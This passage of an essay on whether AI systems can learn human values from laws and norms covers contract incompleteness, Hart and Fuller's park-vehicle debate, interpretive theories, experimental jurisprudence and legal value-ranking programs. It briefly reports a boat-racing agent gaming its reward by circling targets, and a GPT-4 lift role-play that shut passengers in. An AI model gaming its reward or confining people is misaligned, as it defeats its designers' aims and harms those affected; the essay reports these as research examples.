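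In practice, people hardly ever write a complete contract. Suppose a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas to a buyer next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement states neither exception. People leave such things out because they can't think of everything and because thinking and drafting cost money. Some circumstances are also impossible for a court to check, and others are hard to describe in words whose meaning is clear in every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this last difficulty open texture.

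Designers of machines face the same obstacles. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

They recognise that the comparison is imperfect, because an employee arrives with interests of her own, whereas a machine's designer chooses its goals. But if the reward function differs from what the designer wants, the machine and its designer pursue different ends, and the same conflict arises as between employee and employer.

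Contracts work because courts and customs fill their gaps. A judge can excuse the seller after the hurricane even though the contract never mentions the weather. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can use this shared background to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. Of the four arguments, theirs supports the norm-based approach most directly, because they argue that what the list omits can be found in a community's laws and customs.

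The incompleteness of contracts is a weaker argument than it first appears that no list of values can be complete. Much of it comes from parties saving on drafting costs, and cheaper drafting would reduce it. Some of it is deliberate, since the parties may prefer to renegotiate when they know more, or to leave the decision to a judge who will know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say only that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily," incomplete.

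A theoretical result further weakens the case for necessity. In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that, under certain conditions, parties lose nothing by being unable to describe future events in advance, as long as they can foresee what those events might be worth to them. They can agree that once an event has happened, each will report what it is, with payments set so that each does best by reporting honestly. The conditions are demanding. The parties must be able to calculate very far ahead, and in the simplest version they can't renegotiate afterwards.

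Even where the conditions hold, the contract works by replacing a list of every event with a way of finding out what has happened and what it is worth. A designer who copied this idea would build a machine that consults people when a new case arises, which is a form of value learning.

### Short lists, finite lists and lists that apply themselves

If the complexity argument is sound, there is no short list of human values. A long list might still exist, and a machine might still learn more detail than anyone could write down. The thesis excludes only goals that designers set directly, and Arbital's entry recommends learning as one way around that limit.

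Fragility is also a problem for machines that learn values from examples. If a complete description of our values takes 1,000 bytes, the examples may never depend on 50 of those bytes, so the machine has no evidence about what they should be. Arbital gives this as a reason to want machines that let people correct them. The norm-based approach could miss values that no law or custom protects because nobody has ever threatened them, such as our wish not to replay one perfect afternoon forever.

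The claim that no finite list can capture human values is more plausible if a list means a set of principles in ordinary words. A trained neural network is a finite collection of numbers and need not contain any such principles, so it could in theory acquire values that nobody can write out. The stronger claim that nothing finite can contain human values would rule out learning them, but it would also imply that people, who are finite, don't have them.

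McDowell's argument about adding two also implies that a list of values can't settle how it applies to particular cases. A written rule in American sales law fills one of the gaps by implying that goods from a merchant are fit for their ordinary purpose, but somebody still has to judge whether these peas are. A machine that infers from a library's rules that readers value quiet has likewise learned the name of a value, but it still has to decide whether a whispered phone call is quiet enough. To do that, it would also have to learn how people judge such cases. Some researchers claim that language models have already learned this from human writing.

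## What counts as the reason behind a norm

The norm-based approach assumes that norms have reasons and that people or machines can identify them. Judges also have to identify reasons when they interpret a law by its purpose, and legal theorists have disagreed for decades about what a purpose is and how much it should count. Much of their debate has been about an imaginary rule, "no vehicles in the park".

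### Hart and Fuller on vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Hart held that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or we could not use it to communicate. He called these the word's core of settled meaning, and the debatable cases around them its penumbra.

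This uncertain fringe is the open texture that also helps keep contracts incomplete. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares judges with AI models, Caputo (2026) quotes two reasons Hart gave why rules for the future are hard to make. Lawmakers don't know which cases will come up, and they haven't decided what they would want in cases they never thought about. A child might bring a noisy motorised toy car, for example, and the council may never have considered how much peace it would give up for children's games. If it hasn't, a judge has no existing purpose to discover, and somebody has to choose.

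A definition can reduce the number of borderline cases without making the rule sensible. Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, jokes that Congress has settled what counts as a vehicle, because federal law defines one as any artificial contrivance that can be used for transport on land. That definition covers skateboards, prams and wheelchairs.

Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who thought that rules settle far less than people suppose. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought the difficult cases that reach appeal courts had misled them. Most cases are like the car, and a judge can decide them without asking what the law ought to be.

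In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the easy cases under a rule banning vehicles from a park depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose some residents want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as standard a vehicle as any car, yet it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Fuller thought we do consider the rule's purpose when we exclude a car, but so quickly that we don't notice. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or protect pedestrians, so we don't need to decide which.

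Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but the second man was doing something much closer to what the law is evidently meant to prevent. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expects the answer to be no.

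Tamanaha's *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (2008) reports that most legal theorists seem to side with Hart. One reason to side with him is that a rule can cover a case in which following it would be wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?* discusses an ambulance that arrives at the gate after somebody in the park has had a heart attack. We might say that the rule excludes the ambulance but the gatekeeper should let it in anyway. Hart can say the same about the truck. But most of what the norm-based approach takes from Fuller still holds, because the gatekeeper needs to know more than the words on the sign.

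Fuller's account also implies that easy cases are weak evidence of a rule's purpose. A ban on cars serves quiet and safety equally well, so we can't tell from it which one the council had in mind. The council's decision about a silent electric car or a brass band would be more informative.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer explains why a rule can fail to serve its purpose in some cases. A restaurant owner whose customers complain about a barking dog might ban dogs. She wants to prevent nuisances, which dogs often cause, and "no dogs" is easier to apply than "no nuisances". The rule is over-inclusive when it excludes a quiet dog and under-inclusive when it allows a screeching parrot.

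If the park rule is meant to keep people on foot safe, it is over-inclusive because it bans the memorial truck and under-inclusive because it allows a galloping horse. If it is meant to keep the park quiet, banning a silent electric car also makes it over-inclusive. We therefore can't tell which cases a rule wrongly covers or leaves out until we know its purpose.

The truck on a pedestal endangers nobody, so the purpose of the rule gives no reason to exclude it. An ambulance driving across the grass does endanger people, but the gatekeeper should admit it because saving a life matters more. A machine that had correctly inferred only that the rule is there for safety would admit the truck but might turn the ambulance away. To handle both cases, it would also need information about other values and how much they weigh against safety.

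Schauer gives several reasons for the gatekeeper to follow the rule even when its purpose doesn't apply. Applying the words is quicker and takes less effort, and it may lead to fewer mistakes. Suppose 100 vehicles reach the gate in a year and five of them would do no harm. A keeper who turns them all away makes five mistakes, while one who judges each vehicle and is right nine times out of ten makes about ten. The first keeper does better unless turning away the harmless vehicles is a much more serious mistake than letting in harmful ones, as it would be if one of the five were an ambulance.

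Rules also help people who disagree about what is right. Council members who would never agree on how to balance cyclists against toddlers may still agree on a sign, and visitors can then plan around it. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that even a community of angels would need rules unless they were also all-knowing, because people with perfect motives can still disagree about what to do.

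The park rule therefore has two reasons. One is the safety of people on foot, and the other is whatever the council gains by having a rule instead of leaving each decision to the keeper. A machine that inferred only the first might allow every harmless vehicle, and visitors could then no longer tell from the sign what to expect.

Lawmakers sometimes write the need for judgment into the rule. *The Cost of Coronavirus Obligations* describes the Scottish regulations of 2020, which forbade people to leave home without a "reasonable excuse" and gave examples, such as buying food or taking exercise. The open-ended exception avoids some over-inclusion, but people have to think about what the lockdown was for to decide whether an unlisted excuse is reasonable.

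### Four senses of "reason"

"The reason for a rule" can mean what its makers intended, what best justifies it, what social function it serves, or why people comply with it. In the park example, all four might be safety, but they differ for laws that make shops close on Sundays.

In 1961 the US Supreme Court considered a Sunday closing law in *McGowan v. Maryland*. A lower court had fined employees of a discount store for selling a few things on a Sunday, including a stapler and some floor wax. The Supreme Court accepted that colonial legislators had originally intended the law to keep the Lord's day holy. It upheld the law anyway because, by then, Sunday closing gave everyone the same day of rest. Someone who agrees with the Court can regard this as the best justification for the law, even though legislators first passed it for a different reason.

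A law's social function is what it does for a society or a group within it, which may help explain why the law lasts. For example, Sunday closing can protect small shopkeepers from large stores that could afford to staff a seventh day, even if no legislator intended this and nobody thinks it justifies the law. Some accounts of function are even further from values. *How to Do Things With Texts*, which treats reading as a form of behaviour, describes the main social function of legal systems as controlling undesirable conduct by coercion. On that account, the Sunday law serves to keep shops shut, but this doesn't explain why keeping them shut is good.

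People's reasons for complying can be different again. A shopkeeper with no opinion about what the law is for may close to avoid a fine or her neighbours' disapproval.

Suppose a law requires shops to close on Sundays, and someone opens a shop without staff, where customers scan and pay for the goods themselves. If the law is meant to keep Sunday holy, the shop should close. If it is meant to let people rest from work, the shop can probably open. If it is meant to protect small shopkeepers, the answer may depend on whether a large chain owns the shop. Knowing why shopkeepers comply with the law would help us predict whether the owner will open on Sundays, but not decide whether she should.

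A machine could look for intentions in the records of debates, but these may be the intentions of people long dead. It could look for functions by comparing places with and without the law, but these may benefit only a few people. Reasons for complying are evidence of what people want, though often they show only that people want to avoid punishment. The best justification is more likely to lead to a value worth acting on, but to find it, the machine must already be able to tell good justifications from bad ones. Some norms may have no good justification, and when there is one, people can state it narrowly, as rest for shop workers, or broadly, as human welfare.

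### Purposivism and textualism

Purposivism is the view that courts should read a law by its purpose. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks set out its best-known version in *The Legal Process*, their 1958 teaching materials. They thought a court should work out what problem the law was meant to deal with, attribute a purpose to it, and interpret its words to carry out that purpose, without giving them a meaning they won't bear. Unless there was clear evidence otherwise, the court should assume that the legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable aims.

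If the council put up its sign after a car hit a child, a court could use Hart and Sacks's method to decide that the rule is there for safety and does not cover the memorial truck. The galloping horse is a harder case, because no ordinary reader would call a horse a vehicle. The method therefore corrects over-inclusive rules more easily than under-inclusive ones.

Textualism is the view that courts should read a law by the ordinary meaning of its words. An Alabama Supreme Court justice, writing for the Federalist Society, describes it as the doctrine that legal texts have an objective meaning, which judges should find and apply.

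Textualists object that a legislature has no single intention for a court to discover. According to Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator*, some legislators never think about an ambiguous point, members of different coalitions want incompatible things, and others hide what they want or are content to let a court decide. Suppose four members of a nine-member council vote for the park rule because they want quiet, three because they want safety, and two in return for support on a different matter. All nine support the rule, but no majority shares a reason for it.

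Purposivists can reply that they don't need to know what was in anyone's mind. Schauer distinguishes what a law's writers intended from the purpose a reasonable person might see it as serving, and thinks Fuller meant the second. Hart and Sacks likewise speak of attributing a purpose to a law. A court can do that from the law's wording, the laws around it and the problem that prompted it, even if the nine council members all had different motives.

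This reply seems right, but it shifts the meaning of "reason" from what the rule's makers intended towards what best justifies the rule. A judge must have some idea of what is reasonable to want in order to decide which purposes a reasonable person would see in a law. A machine using this method would need the same idea before it started.

Textualism doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Law & Liberty points out that if legislators leave questions open, the text they pass may not settle them. *Standard Textualism* argues that ordinary language is loose, so judges who rely on it produce flexible standards rather than the clear rules that textualists promise. Courts also move between the two methods. According to *Brighton v Will*, an article on animal welfare law, literal reading was popular in Australia until the 1970s and 1980s, but courts there now consider a law's context from the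 start, even if the words seem clear.

A textualist could accept that laws have purposes and that a machine might learn about human values by studying those purposes. The dispute is mainly about authority, because a judge who follows a law's purpose over its text may be overruling the people who enacted it. The same worry arises when a machine acts on what it has learned. A machine working as a library attendant, for example, isn't entitled to ignore a sign banning phone calls just because it understands the reason for the ban.

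### Dworkin's constructive interpretation

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin turned the search for the best justification into a general method, which he called constructive interpretation. A judge using it looks for the principles that show the law in its best light. These principles must fit the existing statutes and decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. If several sets of principles fit well enough, the judge chooses the morally best one.

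Dworkin illustrated the method in *Law's Empire* (1986) with an English case. A car accident killed a woman's daughter and injured her husband and other children. She was at home, and suffered severe shock about two hours later when she saw her family in hospital. She sued the drivers responsible. Courts had already compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident, but not someone who first saw the victims in hospital.

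Dworkin lists six principles that might explain the earlier decisions. The judge can rule out one of them, that only physical injury deserves compensation, because it contradicts those decisions. But two of the remaining principles differ on what careless people owe. One requires them to pay for any injury they could reasonably have foreseen, while the other makes an exception when paying would impose a ruinous burden, out of all proportion to their fault. Caputo cites the case as one in which several answers are consistent with precedent. To choose between the two principles, a judge has to decide whether it is worse to leave a victim without compensation or to ruin someone over a moment's carelessness.

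The method can be written in a line. If *R* stands for a set of principles:

Choose the *R* with the highest *M(R)* among those for which *F(R)* ≥ *t*

*F* is how well the principles fit past law, *t* is the least fit the judge will accept, and *M* is how good the principles are morally. Past law is evidence about *F*, but the judge must supply *M*. Dworkin thought that deciding how much fit to require also involved moral and political judgment, so the judge must supply *t* as well.

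A machine might also try to learn *M* from the law, but with this method it needs some version of *M* to interpret the law. It could start with a rough version, interpret the law, and use the result to improve *M*. But two machines that started with different versions could then read the same cases, arrive at different principles, and each conclude that the law confirms its own.

The machine could avoid this by learning *M* from surveys of people's moral judgments, or from their writing about right and wrong. That may be a sensible way to use Dworkin's method, but some of the machine's values would then come from outside the law, so constructive interpretation cannot be their only source. Dworkin didn't mean it to be, since he was describing judges who already have moral convictions. The law is still useful because it rules out principles that don't fit it. Caputo adds that judges rely more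 on values when a new case differs in important ways from earlier ones, so a machine would most need an independent *M* in the unfamiliar cases where people would most like help from the law.

### Experiments on letter and purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on readers to share their reactions to their examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* notes that such examples appeal to intuitions that a wider audience supposedly shares. Researchers have since tested whether people share them.

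In 2020 Struchiner, Hannikainen and colleagues reported four studies, mostly with Brazilian volunteers. In the first, 272 people read about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had annoyed its customers. Of these readers, 97% thought a customer with a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48% thought a customer with a guide dog did, and 7% thought a customer with a goldfish did.

In the second study, the researchers gave 200 people cases about four rules: no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station, no phones in class and no shoes in the house. They varied whether somebody broke the letter of the rule and whether they defeated its purpose. The ban on shoes, for instance, was meant to keep the floor clean, so wearing brand-new shoes indoors broke only its letter, while walking in with muddy bare feet defeated only its purpose. Participants judged that the rule was broken in about 62%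 of the cases like the new shoes, but in only 22% of the cases like the muddy feet. Both letter and purpose affected their judgments, but letter had the larger effect.

The other two studies complicate this result. In the third, the researchers asked different groups, 175 people in all, different questions about 24 borderline cases. In one case, the law banned sending text messages while driving, and a driver dictated a message to his phone and then caused a serious accident. People's judgments of whether someone had broken a rule correlated about as strongly with how blameworthy others found the person (0.61) as with whether others thought the person had broken the letter of the rule (0.55).

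In the fourth study, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When they weren't asked about blame, cases like the new shoes and cases like the muddy feet scored almost the same, 3.46 and 3.54. When they were also asked whether the person was to blame, the scores were 4.58 and 3.45. The results fit two explanations. People may say "she broke the rule" partly to criticise her, and answer more literally once they can criticise her separately. Or they may always think of a rule as its text, but sometimes let their disapproval distort how they apply it.

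*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* tested the park rule with a different method. Participants saw pairs of possible vehicles and chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of the sign, or the bigger nuisance in a park. Judgments about violations again reflected both the sign's wording and the intention behind it.

The preference for the letter also appears outside Brazil. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found it across 15 countries, though its strength varied a great deal. Legal experts were more likely than other people to set aside their moral opinion of the act. In a related experiment, giving pairs of players an incentive to coordinate without communicating made them keep closer to the literal meaning. This supports Schauer's argument that the words of a rule help people coordinate when they disagree.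 The studies had 5,794 participants in all.

Following the letter of a law may also reduce bias. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy for one side swayed them less when they were told to follow a law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider what the legislature intended.

These experiments make people's verdicts about rules harder to use as evidence of their values. A machine trained on the majority verdict that new shoes break the rule might wrongly infer that people care about shoes more than clean floors. The verdicts may also reflect a wish for predictable rules, or blame for the person involved, and the balance of verdicts can change with the questions people are asked.

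### How language models read the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with a conversation in which the language model GPT-4 played a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model shut two passengers in the lift to protect them. It later let them out because it judged that keeping them there might do more harm. The model had applied the same rule in two different ways.

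In a larger test, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They used five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to judge whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The models' judgments differed in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two of those. One of the two required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

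Part of this disagreement may be about when a rule applies. Taken literally, the rule about equality requires even a cake recipe to affirm equal rights, while a judge who considers the rule's purpose might require only that the recipe not deny them. The figures also come from medium-sized models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may agree more often. A conversation counted as a disagreement even if only one model differed from the rest, so the figures don't mean that the models usually split evenly.

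He and colleagues also told the models to read the rules either narrowly or broadly, much like a textualist or a purposivist. When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the verdicts the models gave without any instruction tended to match the broad reading. This differs from people's preference for the letter of a rule, but the rules were different too. "Minimize existential risks for humanity" is much less specific than "no shoes in the house".

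To get the five models to agree, the researchers then tested twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Giving every model the same method usually reduced disagreement, though some methods worked for one rule and not for another.

He and colleagues also used a model to rewrite five rules that a single judge model had applied inconsistently across the twelve methods. They measured inconsistency by entropy, which is zero when all twelve verdicts agree and one when they are evenly split. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. Rewriting it to require that answers "not promote or condone" such acts reduced the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but an answer that doesn't mention torture satisfies the new wording and arguably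 breaks the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts don't necessarily match what the rule-makers intended.

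## Methods for deriving values from norms and decisions

Knowing the purposes of many rules isn't enough to know what people value, because purposes conflict and some matter more than others. Researchers have developed exact methods for two parts of the remaining inference. Computer scientists who study legal reasoning have a method for inferring a ranking of values from court decisions, and the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has a formula for inferring one value from another that it serves.

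### From court decisions to a ranking of values

In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed that computer models of legal argument should take account of the law's purposes. When two rules conflict, a judge can compare the social ends the rules serve, and past decisions show how judges have made such comparisons. Ten years later, Bench-Capon and Sartor's *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* turned the proposal into a formal method. The method assumes, as purposivists do, that rules serve ends, but it uses the outcomes of disputes as evidence.

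The method describes each case by its factors, which are features that give a reason to decide for one side, such as that the plaintiff (the person suing) was earning a living at the time. Each factor has a value, the good that the law promotes by deciding for that side when the factor is present. Factors that favour the same side can combine into a rule, such as "if the plaintiff was earning a living on his own land, decide for the plaintiff". A stronger rule for the other side can override it.

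A decision then yields a ranking in three steps:

1. Take a decided case to which two opposing rules apply.
2. Infer from the decision that the court preferred the winning side's rule.
3. Infer that the values which this rule promotes outrank the values which the losing rule promotes.

If F₁ stands for the factors in the winning rule, F₂ for those in the losing rule, and val(F) for the values attached to a set of factors, the result is:

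val(F₁) > val(F₂)

This isn't a proof, since the judge may have been thinking of something that neither rule mentions. Bench-Capon and Sartor defend the second step by arguing that anyone who believes these rules explain the decision must assume it. They compare the step to the way scientists support a theory with observations.

### Three disputes over wild animals

Berman and Hafner's example, which Bench-Capon and Sartor also use, consists of three cases in which one person was pursuing wild animals and another interfered.

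In *Pierson v Post*, the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when the defendant killed it and carried it off. The plaintiff lost because he had never possessed the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the plaintiff made his living luring wild ducks to his pond and shooting them for sale. The defendant maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away, and the plaintiff won. In *Young v Hitchens*, both men fished for a living. While the plaintiff was closing his nets around some fish, the defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and caught them, and the defendant won.

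Bench-Capon and Sartor describe these cases with four factors and three values. If the plaintiff did not possess the animal, that favours the defendant, because a clear test of ownership discourages needless lawsuits, a value they call "less litigation". If the plaintiff was on his own land, that favours him, because the law protects people's enjoyment of their property. If either man was earning his living, that favours him, because the law encourages productive work.

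| Case | Reasons for the plaintiff | Reasons for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | None | No possession (less litigation) | Defendant |
| *Keeble* | Livelihood (productivity); own land (property) | No possession (less litigation) | Plaintiff |
| *Young* | Livelihood (productivity) | No possession (less litigation); livelihood (productivity) | Defendant |

*Pierson* ranks nothing, because all the listed reasons favour the same side. *Keeble* does involve a conflict, and the plaintiff's reasons won:

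productivity and property > less litigation

In *Young* the defendant's reasons won:

productivity and less litigation > productivity

The result from *Young* provides very little information. Productivity appears on both sides, so anyone who sees some good in avoiding lawsuits would accept that result. The result from *Keeble* is more informative, but it doesn't show whether productivity would have outranked less litigation if property hadn't been on the same side as productivity.

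Settling that requires deciding whether it mattered that Keeble owned the pond. Berman and Hafner thought it played no significant part. If they are right, Keeble won because he was earning his living, so productivity outranks reducing litigation. Young then lost only because his opponent was also earning a living, so Young's lack of possession decided the case.

Suppose instead that owning the pond did matter. Productivity and property together outranked less litigation in *Keeble*, but productivity alone might rank below it. Young was fishing at sea and had only his livelihood in his favour, so he would then have lost because he hadn't yet caught the fish. This account also fits all three decisions, but it reverses the ranking of productivity and less litigation.

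The difference would matter if someone scared off ducks that a professional hunter was pursuing on common land. The hunter wins if productivity ranks above reducing litigation, and loses if the ranking is reversed. If we keep every factor and add no assumptions, the three precedents don't decide the case.

Bench-Capon and Sartor call such accounts theories and suggest ways to choose between them. A good theory explains many precedents, doesn't contradict itself, is simple, and relies as little as possible on preferences that no precedent supports. The theory that puts productivity first does better on the last test, because its rival has to assume that less litigation outranks productivity, which none of the three decisions shows. The productivity-first theory needs only the result from *Young*, which follows if two good things together are better than one of them. Bench-Capon and Sartor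 find that assumption reasonable in most contexts, though it fails when two values interfere with each other.

But the theory that puts productivity first gets its support from *Keeble* by leaving out the plaintiff's ownership of the pond. A lawyer for the other side can always raise a factor that a theory omits. The choice between the simpler theory and the more complete one depends on what the judges relied on, so Bench-Capon and Sartor think it requires reading the full judgments.

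The method also produces an order of values without weights. Suppose property ranks first, productivity second and less litigation third. A poacher catches a saleable animal on another man's land, and the landowner claims it. Deciding for the poacher would promote productivity and less litigation, while deciding for the landowner would promote property. The computer scientist Henry Prakken proposed deciding such cases by the highest-ranking value that the two sides don't share, so the landowner wins however many lesser values favour the poacher. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept this result for poaching but suspect that in other cases several lesser values could outweigh a greater one. The order alone can't show when that happens, and neither can a list of values.

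### What the CATE and AGATHA programs did

Three cases are too few to show whether rankings of this kind explain a body of law. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, tried the method on 32 American trade secret disputes, in which a business typically accuses someone of using confidential information. They used a program called CATE (Case Theory Editor), in which a person chooses the cases, factors and preferences. The program checks the preferences for contradictions and turns the finished theory into code that decides cases.

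Chorley and Bench-Capon took 26 factors from CATO, an earlier program for teaching law students to argue, and grouped them under five values. One factor is that the plaintiff took security measures, and another is that the defendant bribed an employee. *HYPO'S legacy*, Bench-Capon's survey of this line of research, explains why factors alone aren't enough. Thirteen factors on each side make more than 8,000 combinations per side and over 67 million possible comparisons, probably more than the number of cases courts have ever decided. Using five values reduces the comparisons to at most 1,024 (32 combinations on each side). A preference a court shows in a case about bribery can then help decide a case about deception, since both factors relate to the same value.

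The five values were making confidentiality agreements, taking reasonable efforts to protect one's secrets, competing by legitimate means, avoiding questionable means, and the material worth of the secret. Chorley and Bench-Capon built three theories from a few cases each:

- For the "safe" theory, they used every factor in the chosen cases and inferred no more than the decisions strictly supported.
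- For the "simple" theory, they used as few factors as would cover the cases.
- For the "value driven" theory, they decided on a ranking first and then picked cases that supported it.

The rankings differed a good deal. The value-driven theory put confidentiality agreements first, legitimate means second and reasonable efforts third. The simple theory put legitimate means first, reasonable efforts second and confidentiality agreements last. The safe theory did not settle whether confidentiality agreements or legitimate means ranked higher. Chorley and Bench-Capon were able to find real precedents for a ranking they had chosen in advance, which is a reason to be cautious about any ranking that someone claims to have found in the law.

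When the single strongest rule decided each case, every theory got at least three of the 18 test cases wrong. The next method added up the weights of all the values on each side. In the value-driven theory, the lowest values had a weight of 0.1, and each step up doubled the previous weight and added 0.1, which gave 0.3 for reasonable efforts, 0.7 for legitimate means and 1.5 for confidentiality agreements. In *Space Aero*, the plaintiff's factors promoted legitimate means (0.7) and material worth (0.1), for a total of 0.8, while the defendant's promoted only reasonable efforts, at 0.3. The plaintiff's total was higher by 0.5, which matches the actual decision in his favor.

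With weights, the theories made the following numbers of mistakes in the 32 cases, which include those Chorley and Bench-Capon had used to build the theories.

| Theory | Mistakes using only the factors chosen for the theory | Mistakes using all 26 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 1 |
| Simple | 1 | 5 |
| Value driven | 2 | 2 |

The simple theory did very well until its ranking was used to determine the importance of factors that had played no part in building it. Chorley and Bench-Capon attribute this to overfitting, or matching the known cases too closely to work on others. The safe theory improved with the extra factors, and the value-driven theory did no worse. Both gave agreements and legitimate means more weight than reasonable efforts. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a ranking of values can capture something real about how courts decide, though Chorley and Bench-Capon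 stress that the sample was small.

It is much weaker evidence for the weights, because they follow from the ranking and the doubling rule. No court showed that confidentiality agreements matter five times as much as reasonable efforts.

A second program, AGATHA, builds theories automatically by simulating an argument between two lawyers (Chorley and Bench-Capon 2004, *AGATHA*). One side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a better one, and each move adds factors and preferences to a theory. AGATHA built ten theories from the three animal cases, including some duplicates. Some theories ranked productivity above less litigation, and others ranked it below.

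They also ran AGATHA on a trade-secret case, *Mason v Jack Daniels*. With four precedents the program found 29 distinct theories, of which 16 favoured the plaintiff and 13 the defendant. With two more precedents it found 202, which split 112 to 90. The extra precedents increased the number of theories instead of narrowing it, because each one gave the imaginary lawyers more to argue about. Most of the 202 theories are presumably poor, since this version of AGATHA could not judge their quality.

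A later version searched for the best theory and, according to Bench-Capon's survey, decided 30 of the 32 cases correctly with an exhaustive search and 29 with a faster one. Bench-Capon also reports that a standard statistical method with no ranking of values decided 161 of 186 trade-secret cases correctly, about 87%. The comparison is rough because the sets of cases differ, but it suggests that a program can predict judges' decisions fairly well without representing what they value. Chorley and Bench-Capon warn that methods which produce bad legal explanations often predict well.

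### The values that people put in

CATO did not include values, so Chorley and Bench-Capon supplied all five and assigned each factor to one of them. They describe the process as "more common sense and knowledge engineering than legal analysis", and they admit that other people might have chosen differently. However, the five values correspond closely to five issues that another team found by analysing trade secrets law directly.

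The method can rank the values it is given but can't add new ones. For example, the defendant in *Keeble* acted out of malice, but none of the four factors covers malice. If someone added a factor for it and a value such as goodwill between neighbours, the decision would show only that productivity, property and goodwill together outrank less litigation. Without those additions, nobody could use the theory to discover that the court cared about malice, even if malice was the main reason for its decision. The list also has no value that would count in favour of the fox.

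The method therefore needs a list of values as an input, although the norm-based approach was meant to make such a list unnecessary. This list is easier to write than a complete specification because it only has to name the values at stake in one area of law, and the decisions partly determine how those values rank. But if someone leaves a value out, the method still produces a ranking, just as an incomplete list of duties still produced an answer for the doctor.

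A failed prediction can sometimes reveal a consideration missing from the list of factors. Most of the weighted theories got a case called *Mineral Deposits* wrong. Chorley and Bench-Capon read the decision and concluded that the court had put great weight on a feature that none of their 26 factors adequately captured. They cite a commentary according to which the owner had lent out the product in confidence. The program's mistake drew their attention to the case, but they had to identify the missing feature themselves.

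People must also supply the factors and link them to values. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that "possession" could be a matter of degree. A hunter may have seen an animal, driven it from cover, wounded it, mortally wounded it or caught it, and someone has to choose where on this scale he gains a claim to it. The majority in *Pierson* referred to an animal that the hunter has caught or mortally wounded. A dissenting judge argued that fox hunting was so useful to society that the law should protect it. If the analyst replaces "earning a living" with "earning a living or helping one's neighbours", Pierson's opponent gains a reason, since foxes were vermin, and the case is no longer one-sided.

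Sometimes the parties dispute whether a factor promotes a particular value. In an imaginary case from Bench-Capon and Sartor, a hospital doctor harms a patient by failing to give a treatment. In an earlier case, a court made a doctor pay for a similar failure, but that doctor had a contract with the patient. The patient now argues that health outranks the doctor's liberty not to act. The doctor replies that the contract had created trust, so the precedent shows only that health and trust together outrank liberty. The patient answers that treating someone in a hospital creates the same trust. Ranking the values can't resolve this disagreement, because it depends on whether hospital treatment and a contract share the features that promote trust.

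### Inferring a value from what it serves

Court decisions cover only the conflicts that people have taken to court. A machine that learns from one person's behaviour has a similar problem, because most people never have the chance to show how they feel about most of the things that could happen to them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want one there, but he has never had occasion to show this by running away from one.

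He calls the task of predicting such attitudes from a limited sample the value generalization problem. It gets harder as machines become more capable, because a machine that can bring about more outcomes needs to know what people think of more of them. A program that chooses the next song needs to know only about music. A much more powerful one might need to know how people would feel about new technologies or unprecedented disasters. (By a "value" de Font-Reaulx means how good or bad a person would judge an outcome to be, and he is happy for readers to call it a desire or preference instead.)

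Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify uses data about similar listeners to predict whether people will enjoy bands they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for highly personal situations or unprecedented events.

Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion would endanger his health. If we know some of a person's values and their beliefs about cause and effect, we can work out many of their other values.

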